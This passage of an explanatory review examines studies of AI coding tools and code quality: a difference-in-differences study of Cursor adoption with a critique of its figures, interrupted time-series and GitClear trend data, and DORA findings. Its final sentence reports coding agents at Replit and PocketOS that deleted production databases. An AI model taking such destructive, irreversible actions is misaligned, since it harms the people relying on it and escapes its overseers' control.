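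Most active projects grow whether or not they adopt Cursor, so comparing these projects before and after adoption would not isolate its effect. He and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in similar projects that did not adopt Cursor from the change in those that did. For example, if analyser warnings rise from 200 to 300 in the adopting projects and from 200 to 240 in the others, 40 of the 100 extra warnings would probably have appeared without Cursor, so the estimated effect is 60 warnings. The adopters then have 25% more warnings than expected (300 / 240 = 1.25).

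The method works only if both groups would have followed similar trends without Cursor. To make this more plausible, the researchers selected 1,380 comparison projects with the same main programming language as the adopters and similar recent activity. They also checked that the two groups had followed similar trends in the months before adoption. These steps can't rule out every other explanation. For example, a team might adopt Cursor because it is about to build a large new feature, which would have added code and warnings anyway.

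The average effects after adoption were:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% |
| Analyser warnings in the project | +30.3% |
| Cognitive complexity of the project | +41.6% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) |

In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as expected and made 55.4% more commits. The increase in commits fell to 14.5% in the second month, and there was no significant gain in output after that, but warnings and complexity stayed higher throughout the six months the researchers followed.

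These results are consistent because lines added are counted per month, while warnings and complexity are totals for the whole project. The increase in new code lasts two months, but the code remains in the project, along with any warnings it contains. More warnings therefore do not necessarily mean worse code.

He and colleagues tested this with a second model, which estimates how each measure depends on the others over time. In that model, a project with 10% more code has about 8% more warnings. For projects of the same size, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings but raised complexity by about 9%. This suggests that most of the extra warnings come from having more code, and that only the added complexity comes from a difference in the code itself.

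However, the researchers list lines of code among the variables their first model controls for. If the model does control for them, the 30.3% should already exclude growth in size, so that growth cannot explain it. The two models make different assumptions, and the researchers do not fully reconcile them.

The second model also estimates how much warnings and complexity slow later work. The paper reports that doubling a project's complexity reduces the lines added in the following month by 64.5%, and that doubling its warnings reduces them by 50.3%. These percentages do not follow from the model's own coefficients, which are −0.718 and −0.588. Since the variables are logarithms, the calculation should be:

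- complexity: 1 − 2^(−0.718) ≈ 39%;
- warnings: 1 − 2^(−0.588) ≈ 33%.

The same coefficients give a slowdown of about 22% for the rise in complexity that actually followed adoption, or about 14% for the rise in warnings. These figures should not be added, because they come from separate models and both measures rise as a project grows.

A slowdown of that size is noticeable but too small to cancel the initial gain. Under the model, cancelling it would require complexity to reach about 4.3 times its earlier level, or warnings 5.9 times. He et al. think it more likely that many developers lost interest in Cursor after the first few weeks. Output stayed higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration, which supports this explanation.

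The configuration file shows only that somebody in the project tried Cursor, and some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools. The median project that adopted Cursor had only three contributors. Coding agents have also improved a lot since early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current tools.

### Trends across many projects

The effect of generative AI on code quality may depend on project size. *GenAI's Hidden Cost* (Niemeyer and Wessel, 2026) used an interrupted time series, comparing trends in 1,091 open-source Python projects before and after generative AI came into wide use. In small and medium projects, code debt began to grow faster. In large projects, code debt remained stable, architectural debt fell faster than before, and design debt increased. Large projects may have stricter reviews or more experienced maintainers, but the trends alone can't show whether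 that is the reason. The method also can't separate the effects of AI from those of anything else that changed at the same time.

GitClear, a company that sells tools for analysing software development, reports a broader decline. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), its latest study covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026, and about a quarter of the commits were AI-assisted. Its main figures are:

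- duplicated code, up 81%;
- moved code, which GitClear treats as a sign of reuse, down 70%;
- changes to code that nobody had touched for a year, down 74%;
- code that hides errors, up 47%.

These trends cover all commits and do not isolate the AI-assisted ones. Other changes in how companies develop software could have contributed to them. GitClear also has a commercial interest in showing that code needs monitoring.

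The duplication figure also conflicts with the Cursor study, where the increase was small and not significant. One reason may be that the two define duplication differently. GitClear counts five repeated lines as duplication, while SonarQube, which He and colleagues used, usually requires at least ten repeated statements or 100 repeated tokens. Other evidence gives more support to the rise in hidden errors. Catching every error at once was the most common issue in AI-marked commits, and changed error handling was the best predictor of failure when agents extended their own code.

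GitClear's earlier research, reported in January 2026 and summarised in its *Atlas of Developer Analytics*, found that heavy AI users produced 4 to 10 times as much lasting code as people who did not use AI, and 9 times as much code that somebody soon rewrote. GitClear attributes part of the productivity difference to who chooses to use AI most, which makes the tool's effect difficult to separate from differences between its users.

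Failures in running software are even harder to trace to particular code. LeadDev cites Google's 2024 DORA report on software delivery, which associated a 25% increase in AI use with 7.2% more instability in releases. This correlation does not show whether generated code caused the failures, or whether teams that used more AI released larger changes with less testing. LeadDev also mentions agents that deleted production databases at two companies, Replit and PocketOS, but that damage came from the agents' actions rather than from faults in code they wrote.
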